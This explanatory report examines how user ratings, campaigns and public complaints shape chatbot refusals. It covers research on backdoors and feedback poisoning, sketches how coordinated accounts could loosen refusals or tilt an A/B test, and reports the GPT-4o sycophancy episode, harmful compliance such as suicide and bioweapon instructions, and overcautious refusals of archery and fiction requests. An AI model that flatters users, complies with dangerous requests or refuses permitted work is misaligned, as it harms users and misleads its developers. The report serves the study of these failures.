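None of these defences would reliably catch the people who ask questions in Hungarian, because their votes are honest. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping requests by subject or language and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of requests of one kind can't dominate the result.

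### Could a campaign change what a chatbot refuses?

Rando and Tramèr, Souly and colleagues, and Sanderson and colleagues all made models comply with harmful requests, but only when a trigger was present. Such a backdoor in a company's chatbot would be a serious security problem, but the chatbot's refusals would look the same to anyone who didn't know the trigger. Hillel and colleagues changed a model's answers for all users, but they did not test refusals. An attacker who wanted to loosen refusals for all users would have to combine these results, without a trigger to separate the bad ratings from everyone else's.

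Some evidence suggests that manipulating refusals through feedback could be easier than planting a false fact. A model that refuses to explain how to get into someone's email often knows how, so the attacker only has to make it choose a different response, as with the insecure code. Data on refusals can also be scarce. A few hundred labels determined how Peng and colleagues' reward model scored refusals, and a few hundred accounts could easily supply that many ratings.

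Honest users vote against an attacker on a public ranking, and in the backdoor experiments their data neither supports nor opposes him. But they might help an attacker who wants to weaken refusals, because many of them dislike justified refusals and mark them down. The company would have to counter those ratings itself, through its written rules and safety training.

The attack would probably work best on borderline requests. Hillel and colleagues' method needs the model to produce the desired response some of the time, so that the attacker can reward it. If a chatbot always refuses to write ransomware, the attacker can only mark down the refusals. The attacker could more easily reward answers to the inconsistently refused requests that Kireyev studied.

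The attack would also be harder against a large company if its success depends on the attacker's share of the ratings. Meta trained its hearts model on a million responses, so an attacker who needed a 5% share would have to supply 50,000 ratings. If only the number of ratings matters, 200 might be enough, or 0.02% of the data. Hillel and colleagues tested shares only down to about 1%, and in the experiments with much smaller shares, the attacker could write the training text.

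Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not evaluate the safeguards in commercial systems. Their experiments had no limit on ratings per account, no filter for suspicious conversations, no separate reward for safety and no safety training afterwards. A limit of ten ratings per account would force an attacker to use 20 accounts to supply 200 ratings. A reviewer who read the attacker's conversations would probably notice that they were odd and repetitive. Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest that later clean training might also undo much of the damage, though it might leave a hidden weakness.

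Checking the request itself may work better than looking for dishonest accounts. Peng and colleagues' refusal validation would work the same way whether a complaint came from an honest user or a campaign, though a campaign could get around it by praising harmful answers instead.

A campaign could also influence a company's choice between versions without affecting training. Suppose a company tests a strict version of its chatbot in 50,000 conversations and a permissive one in another 50,000. Fifty people each make four requests that only the strict version refuses, and they give every refusal a thumbs-down. If half of them get each version, they add 100 thumbs-down ratings to the strict version and none to the other, a difference of 0.2 percentage points. That is as large as the fall in the earlier example of an A/B test. Unlike the Arena attackers, these people don't need to know which version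 they are using. Producing the same difference in a test ten times as large would take ten times as many people.

None of these research teams reports a real campaign of this kind against a company's chatbot. In January 2025, Huang and colleagues published the nearest thing to evidence from practice, a statement by Chatbot Arena that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. The statement covers only one website and only the attempts it had noticed. Hillel and colleagues say they have contacted major AI companies about the weakness they found. A company might have trouble recognising such a campaign in its records, since a coordinated group that marks down refusals it really dislikes leaves the same ratings as users acting independently.

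## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user feedback helping to make a commercial chatbot worse involved no attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May, which lists users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the probable causes. Neither explanation includes data on refusals, so the case's relevance to refusal policy has to be inferred.

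### From release to rollback

OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. OpenAI later said the model tried to please users in ways that went beyond flattery, such as validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. One user mockingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

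OpenAI monitored usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, 27 April, it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. A system prompt is easy to edit but affects a model's responses less than further training does, so on Monday the company began restoring an earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday afternoon, according to Fortune, Altman wrote that all free users had the old version back and that paying users would hopefully get it later that day.

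The rollback fixed less than OpenAI's first statement implied. The company said users now had a version with "more balanced behavior". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this was a version from late March that staff called GG, and it was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too eager to please. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

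### The cause OpenAI proposed

OpenAI said that a "primary reward signal" had been holding sycophancy in check, but did not say what that signal measured. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data, and memory, which is what ChatGPT retains about a user from past conversations. The feedback change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

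OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. It believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, and that the new signal, based on user ratings, had probably amplified the shift because ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

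Several changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user asks whether to put his savings into the soggy-cereal café, and the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.4 points above a flattering one. Three new signals each score the flattering answer 0.15 points higher. The frank answer still leads by 0.25 if OpenAI adds one of them and by 0.10 if it adds two, but the flattering answer leads by 0.05 if it adds all three. OpenAI normally tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model, so a fault like this would first appear in the combined model. But the real changes were not all reward signals, and OpenAI did not explain how memory or fresher data would have weakened the primary signal.

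Journalists' sources inside the company attributed a larger role to user feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams examined the update's components and found one cause, too much weight in training on conversations users liked. A Wall Street Journal article, reposted in Low's *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025), describes a longer history. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two responses and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI used the results to train GPT-4o. Staff called the method LUPO ("local user preference optimization"). Early versions trained heavily this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, but one did far better than expected when OpenAI entered it anonymously on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Because of that result, engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff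 had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

If this account is right, it may explain why the March version was already sycophantic. OpenAI presents the thumbs signal as an addition in the April update, so it can't have caused the earlier fault, but training on side-by-side choices could have contributed. The thumbs signal would then have added to a tendency that older feedback had helped create.

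It is unclear from these accounts how much of the sycophancy came from ratings. OpenAI could find out by training the model again with every change except the thumbs signal and comparing the two versions, but neither of its statements reports such a comparison. The evidence supports the claim that ratings contributed, which also fits the laboratory experiments on feedback training, but it doesn't show that the update would have been fine without them. Some press coverage ignored this distinction. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, for example, attributed the weakening of the main signal to the rating system alone, whereas OpenAI attributed it to all the changes together.

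### Why the review missed it

Before the launch, OpenAI put the combined model through its usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result in April |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared test questions | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model feels to experienced staff who use it | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
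| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models, already prohibited flattering users or agreeing with them all the time. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as a model mirroring its users and users relying emotionally on a model, but had not made this research part of its launch process. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

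The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. Training made responses that earn a thumbs-up more likely, and the test counted thumbs-ups, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well on it, as would one that had improved. Usage figures might have provided a separate check, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people who tried the new version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back to it daily. The expert testers, who were not judging the model by its popularity, were the ones who noticed a problem.

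Accounts differ on how clearly staff described the sycophancy before launch. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company also says staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal test finding. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had a fairly specific warning before launching the update.

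OpenAI had to choose between favourable numbers and the unease of a few experts. It went with the numbers, a decision it described in its second statement as "the wrong call". It added that user feedback is critical to its decisions but that it is responsible for interpreting the feedback correctly. An OpenAI representative similarly admitted on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback, as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

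### The same users as cause and remedy

User feedback also helped end the episode. The people in the A/B test had liked HH, but once everyone had it, OpenAI's most vocal users complained that ChatGPT was praising them absurdly and telling them they were geniuses. The company considered user feedback when it decided that weekend to act, and in its first statement it thanked everyone who had spoken up.

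One likely reason for the contrast is that praise, though pleasant at first, becomes tiresome with repetition. OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users could also compare responses once they posted them, and those who learned that the chatbot called everyone a genius had reason to discount its praise. The people who complained in public were also self-selected and may have disliked flattery more than most.

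The public complaints were more informative than the ratings. Anyone at OpenAI could read the reply about the soggy-cereal café and see what was wrong with it, whereas a thumbs-up on that reply would only have increased the count of positive ratings.

User complaints were a poor way to detect the milder sycophancy that came before and after the April update. In March, Altman and other leaders received emails from delighted people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Times that these messages made the company realise it should pay attention to the chatbot's new behaviour. Most rating systems, however, would have recorded them as praise.

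The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. How far the chatbot caused these crises is disputed, and OpenAI and others say the answer isn't yet clear. But some of these people used ChatGPT for many hours every day, so a company that tracked ratings and return visits would probably have counted them as satisfied customers. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

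The March version remained ChatGPT's default after the rollback, and OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o as the default until August, when it released GPT-5. Public protest had ended the worst flattery within days because the change was sudden and easy to mock.

### What follows for refusals

If training on user ratings made GPT-4o less likely to disagree, it may also have made the model less likely to refuse. The ratings OpenAI used in April presumably included some thumbs-downs on justified refusals. OpenAI did not say in either of its statements whether it corrected those ratings, as Peng and colleagues did, or removed them.

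The case doesn't show that ChatGPT refused less after the update. OpenAI published no figures on it, and the company's safety evaluations, which mainly test for direct harm by malicious users, did not stop the launch. Those evaluations would probably have caught a large increase in harmful compliance but might have missed a small one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers safety testing of the next major model, reports that recent models do almost perfectly on the company's standard test for forbidden requests, and that the test is no longer useful for detecting small changes. If OpenAI relied on that test in April, it could have missed a modest loosening on borderline requests.

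A new reward signal would also have the most effect on borderline requests. In the café example, the three added signals together favoured the flattering answer by 0.45 points. Suppose they favoured answering over refusing by the same amount. If the primary signal favours refusing to write ransomware by a full point, the refusal still scores 0.55 higher than an answer. If it favours refusing a chemistry question that the rules only just forbid by 0.3 points, the answer now scores 0.15 higher. A company that tested only with requests for ransomware would see no change. Its filters would also block the same things as before, since the reward signals change only the model.

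Later results from OpenAI suggest that less sycophantic models don't always comply less with harmful requests. GPT-5's main chat model was far less sycophantic than GPT-4o. On OpenAI's harder set of test conversations, it did significantly better on requests for help with crimes but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, though OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual content to be of low severity. The comparison can't isolate the effect of sycophancy, because OpenAI had also changed its safety training, which it credits for the improvement on crime.

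The most serious reports about GPT-4o also don't settle the question. A California teenager, Adam Raine, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, before the April update. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but in its final messages before he took his life in April, it gave him instructions on a method, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This was a grave case of harmful compliance, but the Times's account does not link it to the thumbs signal. OpenAI later gave a different explanation for such failures, saying that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations.

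Some of the April failures were partly failures to refuse and partly failures to disagree. If a user asks for encouragement to act on an impulse and the chatbot urges caution, it has declined part of the request. The Decoder mentions an experiment in which ChatGPT applauded acute psychotic episodes. A test that only counts how often a model refuses forbidden requests could easily miss such a response, because the user may not have requested anything forbidden.

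### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its second statement, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when its only evidence was staff's impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version before release, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

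OpenAI did run sycophancy tests for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Its evaluators scored the sycophancy of responses to conversations like those in real use, and OpenAI used the scores as a reward signal in training. The table gives the published results, where a lower score is better.

| Model | Sycophancy score on prepared conversations | Change in real conversations, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
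| GPT-4o | 0.145 | – |
| GPT-5, main chat model | 0.052 | 69% less common for free users, 75% less for paying users |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 | Not reported |

This was a more direct remedy than weakening the thumbs signal, because it rewarded frank responses during training. However, a score becomes a less reliable measure once it is used in training, an example of Goodhart's law. If the same scoring method produced the first column of results, part of the improvement may reflect the model learning what earns a good score. The figures from real conversations are more reassuring because OpenAI took them from a random sample of responses in early A/B tests, though it called them preliminary.

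OpenAI's published testing then shifted towards emotional dependence and mental health. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) and *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), which cover later default models in ChatGPT, have sections on mental health and emotional reliance but none on sycophancy. The subjects overlap, but a chatbot can call a bad business plan brilliant without making the user emotionally dependent on it. OpenAI may still run the sycophancy test internally, but outsiders can't tell from these two documents whether the 2025 gains on sycophancy have lasted.

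The August 2026 document also shows how OpenAI now handles conflicting test results. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of responses from a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed the company's rules, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant but released the model anyway, reporting that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments. It said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. OpenAI had also gone ahead in April 2025 when live tests looked better than another check. But this time, by its account, the live tests measured bad responses, which is a better safeguard than measuring whether users liked the model. OpenAI also published the decline, which is closer to the openness it had promised.

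### Ratings in training since then

OpenAI still uses user feedback. In its first statement, it promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, OpenAI says it has "changed how we use feedback" and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness. It also says it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. HH, the April update, had done well on that measure, so tracking return visits alone would not have prevented the mistake.

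GPT-5 includes a router that decides which of several models answers each request. OpenAI trains it continuously on signals that include when users switch models and which responses they prefer. If users often switch away from a model that has refused them, the router could in principle learn to send such requests to a different model. OpenAI doesn't report that this happens, and it also trains the router on measured correctness.

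Commercial pressure worked against the lessons of April. After some users found GPT-5 cold, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. As it had promised after the rollback, OpenAI also let customers choose a personality for their chatbot, such as "candid" or "friendly". This lets the company offer a warmer chatbot to those who want one without changing the default for everyone else, but it doesn't protect users whom a warmer chatbot would harm.

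In December, Altman told staff in a memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The Wall Street Journal, which reported the memo, wrote that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had adjusted its training so that feedback would not have too much influence, and that it balances feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, took the memo to mean that OpenAI would accept more sycophancy to increase engagement, but the quoted words don't establish that. None of these statements specifies how much weight ratings now have in training.

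In his memo, however, Altman wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena, as an example of using the signals better. Pasch found that voters on that site rarely prefer a refusal, so a model trained to climb the ranking would gain by refusing less often, whether or not the refusals were justified, unless OpenAI's other reward signals and safety checks prevented it.

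## Refusal rules changed after public complaints and campaigns

The April 2025 update changed GPT-4o through training, where nobody outside OpenAI could see how user ratings affected it. Companies also openly loosen or tighten refusals after public criticism. Some of that criticism is spontaneous, such as a user's post about a question the chatbot wouldn't answer, and some comes from organised campaigns, such as those for and against gun control. Companies also face commercial pressure to keep subscribers and satisfy investors. These pressures often coincide, and companies seldom explain which ones influenced a rule change.

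### GPT-5.3 Instant

OpenAI said it updated ChatGPT's most-used model in March 2026 partly because of complaints about refusals. According to its launch announcement, *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026), users had said that the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely and could sound preachy on sensitive subjects. OpenAI said the new model made significantly fewer unnecessary refusals and moralised less before answering, but gave no figures for either claim. It also did not say how many people had complained or through which channel.

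OpenAI illustrated the change with a user who wants help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant gave the formulas for range, height and flight time but declined to do calculations for hitting a real target because they could make a weapon more effective. It offered to use invented numbers and asked whether the question was about a game, a story, physics or real archery. GPT-5.3 Instant agreed to help straight away and asked for the arrow's weight, the bow's strength and the distance. In its worked example, an arrow that leaves the bow at 91 metres a second would fly about 845 metres without air resistance, though real arrows reach 350 metres at most.

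Users would have had good reason to complain about the older answer. Archery is an ordinary sport, and the formula that GPT-5.2 Instant supplied for invented numbers works equally well for real ones, so the partial refusal protected nobody. But OpenAI concedes that the older model eventually answered the question, and objects mainly to its long preamble about what it couldn't do. A company can shorten preambles without refusing fewer requests, so the example is little evidence of how much the refusals changed. VentureBeat reported that the older model "often" refused questions that broke no rules, whereas OpenAI had said "sometimes".

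OpenAI measured complaints about factual errors more carefully. It took conversations that users had flagged for such errors, removed identifying details and used them to test the new model. A user's flag alone was not enough for an answer to count as false. False claims fell by 22.5% with web search and by 9.6% without it. OpenAI published no similar test using conversations that users had flagged as mistaken refusals.

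### What the safety tests found

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports the model's safety test scores on difficult conversations modelled on real use. Each score is the share of responses that contained nothing OpenAI's rules prohibit, so a score of 0.926 means that 7.4% of responses broke the rules.

| Subject | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
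| Non-violent crime | 0.656 | 0.832 | 0.921 |
| Hate speech | 0.959 | 0.851 | 0.868 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.981 |
| Biology | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Self-harm | 0.874 | 0.923 | 0.895 |
| Violent crime | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.926 |
| Sexual content | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.866 |
| Graphic violence | 0.889 | 0.852 | 0.781 |

Compared with GPT-5.2 Instant, the new model broke the rules more often on sexual content (13.4% of responses, up from 7.4%) and self-harm (10.5%, up from 7.7%). On non-violent crime, it broke them less than half as often (7.9%, down from 16.8%). The scores for graphic violence and violent crime also fell, but OpenAI says those falls have low statistical significance, so chance could explain them. The graphic violence score fell the most in the table and the change still had low significance, so the test probably contains few conversations on that subject.

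OpenAI says GPT-5.3 Instant is better on average than GPT-5.1 Instant and worse than GPT-5.2 Instant. But GPT-5.3 Instant has the lowest plain average of the eight scores, at 0.905, compared with 0.909 for GPT-5.1 Instant and 0.916 for GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI's ranking holds if the average also includes three tests of long conversations with simulated users about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. On these tests, GPT-5.3 Instant did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance (0.992, up from 0.952) and slightly worse on the other two. OpenAI does not explain how it calculated its average.

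OpenAI built this test around cases that its existing models handled badly. The new model does worse on hard cases involving sexual content and self-harm, but OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic, so they don't measure how many people would receive a bad response.

OpenAI also looked at self-harm conversations in live experiments and saw no increase in undesirable responses. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed, and it made the same promise about GPT-5.6 Sol in August. One possible reason for the disagreement is that live experiments contain few difficult conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 were a hard case about self-harm, an experiment with 100,000 conversations would contain about ten. At the failure rates from the test, the old model would fail on 0.8 of them on average and the new one on 1.1, a difference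 too small to detect.

OpenAI reported no live results for sexual content, pointing instead to additional safeguards in ChatGPT meant to stop prohibited material. Developers can also use the model in their own products, and OpenAI does not say whether the same safeguards apply there.

The biggest gap in the published results is the rate of mistaken refusals, which is what users had complained about. The system card doesn't give this rate, and it can't be worked out from the scores, because a model that refused every request would score 1.000 on every subject. The results therefore show a possible harm from the update but not the size of its benefit. The closest measure of helpfulness on a sensitive subject is HealthBench, a test with 5,000 conversations about health, on which the score fell from 55.4% to 54.1%. The new model was better at asking for missing information and expressing uncertainty,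 but worse at deciding when to send someone for emergency care.

OpenAI does not say that loosening refusals caused the lower safety scores. If the company had made the model more willing to answer everything, the score for non-violent crime should have fallen too, but it rose more than any other. OpenAI may have loosened refusals on some subjects and tightened them on others, or the lower scores may come from unrelated changes in training. The complaints about GPT-5.2 Instant were at least partly right, since OpenAI accepted that the model had refused questions it should have answered. It is unclear whether the company corrected those refusals without also making the model comply with more harmful requests.

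### A refusal that one user could check

Users can sometimes show that a refusal was mistaken without the company's help. In Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026), a journalist who also writes fiction described asking Claude Sonnet 5 for a story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on some religious claims. Claude refused, even after the journalist explained that the story was fiction. The journalist then entered the same prompts in a new conversation, and Claude wrote the story. One of the two responses must have been wrong, and it was almost certainly the refusal, since nothing in the request looks harmful.

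The journalist's explanation was weaker. Refusals seemed to increase after the US government accused Fable 5 of being a security risk, so the journalist suspected that Anthropic had tightened safeguards on all its models to satisfy officials. The article's only evidence for this is the order of events. When the journalist deliberately pushed several Claude models on a later weekend, only one of about six conversations met real resistance. The complaint was right about the story, but one person's experience couldn't establish how common such refusals were or why they happened.

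### OpenAI's promise to relax its restrictions

In 2025 OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's safeguards after the family of Adam Raine sued the company over his death. The safeguards did weaken in long conversations, a real fault that the company had acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most*.

Other users complained that the tighter safeguards had made ChatGPT too restrictive, and some cancelled their subscriptions, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Will Soon Roll Back Some Of Its Most Controversial Changes*. In October 2025 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made the chatbot "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said the company had since dealt with the serious risks and could offer a less restrictive version to those who wanted it.

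It is reasonable to argue that a company that can't tell which users are vulnerable has to restrict everyone to protect a few. If one user in 200 is vulnerable, the other 199 gain nothing from the restrictions. But the harm to the one may be far greater than the annoyance to the rest, and the 199 would outvote him in any count of ratings or cancellations. OpenAI's published evidence that it had reduced the risks was the 65–80% fall in inadequate responses to sensitive conversations. That figure covered only harmful or unsuitable answers, and the company did not report how many harmless conversations the restrictions had disrupted.

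### The fate of adult mode

Altman also promised in his post that verified adults would be able to get erotica from ChatGPT from December. This answered complaints from users who wanted a different rule. OpenAI's rules prohibited erotica, so refusing it was justified in the sense used here, whereas refusing the archery question was a mistake because the rules allowed it. Altman defended the change on grounds of personal freedom, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Adult Mode, Days After Shutting Down Sora*. He wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age ratings for films.

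OpenAI missed its December date for adult content in ChatGPT, then a target of early 2026. When it released GPT-5.3 Instant, a spokesperson told VentureBeat that the model did not support adult content and that there was no timetable for it. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) calls the episode a five-month saga.

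The people who stopped Adult Mode knew about risks that the users asking for it did not. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's well-being advisory board unanimously opposed the plan, and that one member feared a sexual chatbot could coach people towards suicide. The age check mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate it would have treated around 12 million of them as adults. Complaints from adults would not have revealed this problem.

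There were financial arguments for and against OpenAI's adult mode. NDTV describes it as a way to increase user engagement, but investors thought the extra business too small to justify the risk, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). OpenAI also found it hard to train models on sexual content after years of training them to avoid it. Thubron adds in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that the company was shifting its focus to business products. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. As of September 2026, it had set no new date and the restrictions still applied, according to the Brazilian newspaper column *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026).

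### The protests over GPT-4o

Users protested the loss of a model more loudly than any single refusal. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. People complained on Reddit and X that they had lost a companion or a tool they relied on, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. Altman called the sudden removal a mistake.

The next dispute was more directly about refusal policy. In September 2025 users noticed that OpenAI was passing some emotional messages meant for GPT-4o to a stricter model. Many objected that they had chosen GPT-4o and were getting a different model. By then the protest included an organised campaign, with the slogan #keep4o, as well as individual complaints.

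In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. The campaign continued with petitions and posts, but this time the company went ahead. The figure could be accurate despite the protest. Even with the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI had in April 2025, 0.1% would be half a million people, enough to fill internet forums for weeks though still a tiny minority.

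The protesters had a good case about the lack of notice, which caused people to lose work they had built around the model. Their attachment to GPT-4o was weaker evidence that its replacements were too strict, because GPT-4o was far more sycophantic than GPT-5. Some of its most devoted users may have been the ones the stricter model was meant to protect.

### Replika and Bing Chat

Replika, a chatbot companion app made by Luka, had allowed romantic and sexual conversations. In February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Around the same time, Replika chatbots began to deflect sexual messages from users worldwide. Many users were distraught, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services.

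In March the company's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, announced that people who had joined before 1 February could have the earlier version back. This made amends to those who had formed attachments under the old rules without restoring those rules for new users. The users' distress was good evidence that withdrawing a companion abruptly can hurt people, but poor evidence about what the rules should be for a 15-year-old who had not yet signed up.

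In a long conversation that February, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft concluded that very long conversations could confuse the model, and limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. The limits applied to every subject, so they also cut off people who were planning holidays or debugging programs. Many users asked for longer conversations, and four days later Microsoft raised the limits to six exchanges and 60 a day.

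Microsoft kept raising the limits over the following months, in steps small enough that it could check for new problems after each one and reverse it if necessary. Users were right to complain that a limit on length is a crude way to prevent strange behaviour, but Microsoft couldn't learn from their complaints how far it could safely raise the limits.

### A message from OpenAI's executives

Pressure to refuse less can also come from inside a company. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step guides that employees said a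 high-school biology student could follow.

OpenAI classified GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it might help people with little training create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but the company lowered the rating that autumn. It suspended the accounts involved and did not notify the authorities, as the law did not require it to.

The executives' concern about researchers was legitimate, as Fable 5's first biology filters show. The Decoder's summary does not say whether researchers had complained to OpenAI or executives were anticipating complaints, and it does not link any particular dangerous answer to the instruction. But an instruction to refuse less often that does not specify which refusals are mistaken resembles the target in the worked example, where a team could reduce complaints by answering requests it should have refused.

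All three Instant models scored 1.000 on biology in the March 2026 system card, but that test may not have covered the requests or the models behind the newspaper's report. A perfect score also leaves no room to detect a later decline.

### The weapons restrictions of October 2026

Most of the complaints so far came from people who wanted fewer refusals, but on 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would refuse more requests. It will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems that someone could misuse, even if the question looks harmless and the user shows no sign of violent intent. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), some limits cover all users, whatever their age or reason for asking. ChatGPT won't reconstruct past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them, or compare in detail how much harm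 attacks caused. Users can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to recognise warning signs.

ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation if the user appears fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such conversations. The company said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September.

OpenAI knows that these rules will block some harmless questions. A historian may have good reasons to ask how an attacker obtained a rifle, and a 16-year-old with the archery question could now get an answer more like GPT-5.2 Instant's. Because the rules require these refusals, the company will not count them as mistakes, so its error rate could stay the same even as it refuses more harmless questions. Adults whom the system wrongly treats as teenagers can prove their age through an outside company, which corrects their case without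 loosening the rule.

Nobody has yet measured the effects. OpenAI planned to introduce the safeguards over the following weeks and to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. Engadget reports that updates will follow every six months.

Many events could have influenced the decision. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published *Killer Apps*, a report on chatbots and violent attacks. According to ASIS International, researchers posed as people interested in violence, and ChatGPT gave one of them maps of a high school campus. Perplexity's chatbot helped in every test and Meta's in 97% of them. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, alleging that it had helped facilitate a mass shooting. Three days later, members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI and Google DeepMind about gun violence, according to a 2026 press release from Rep. Valerie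 Foushee's office, *Reps. Valerie Foushee, Mike Thompson, Gun Violence Prevention Task Force*.

Another report in October, by the non-profit Common Sense Media, found that the teen version of ChatGPT often alerted parents late, or not at all, to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the same report as showing that the promised safeguards weren't working.

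OpenAI had also been working on its approach to violence for months. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explained that approach in April, and its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) set out protections for teenagers in July. The October rules may therefore reflect a mix of outside pressure, the company's own plans and what it learned from its referrals to the police.

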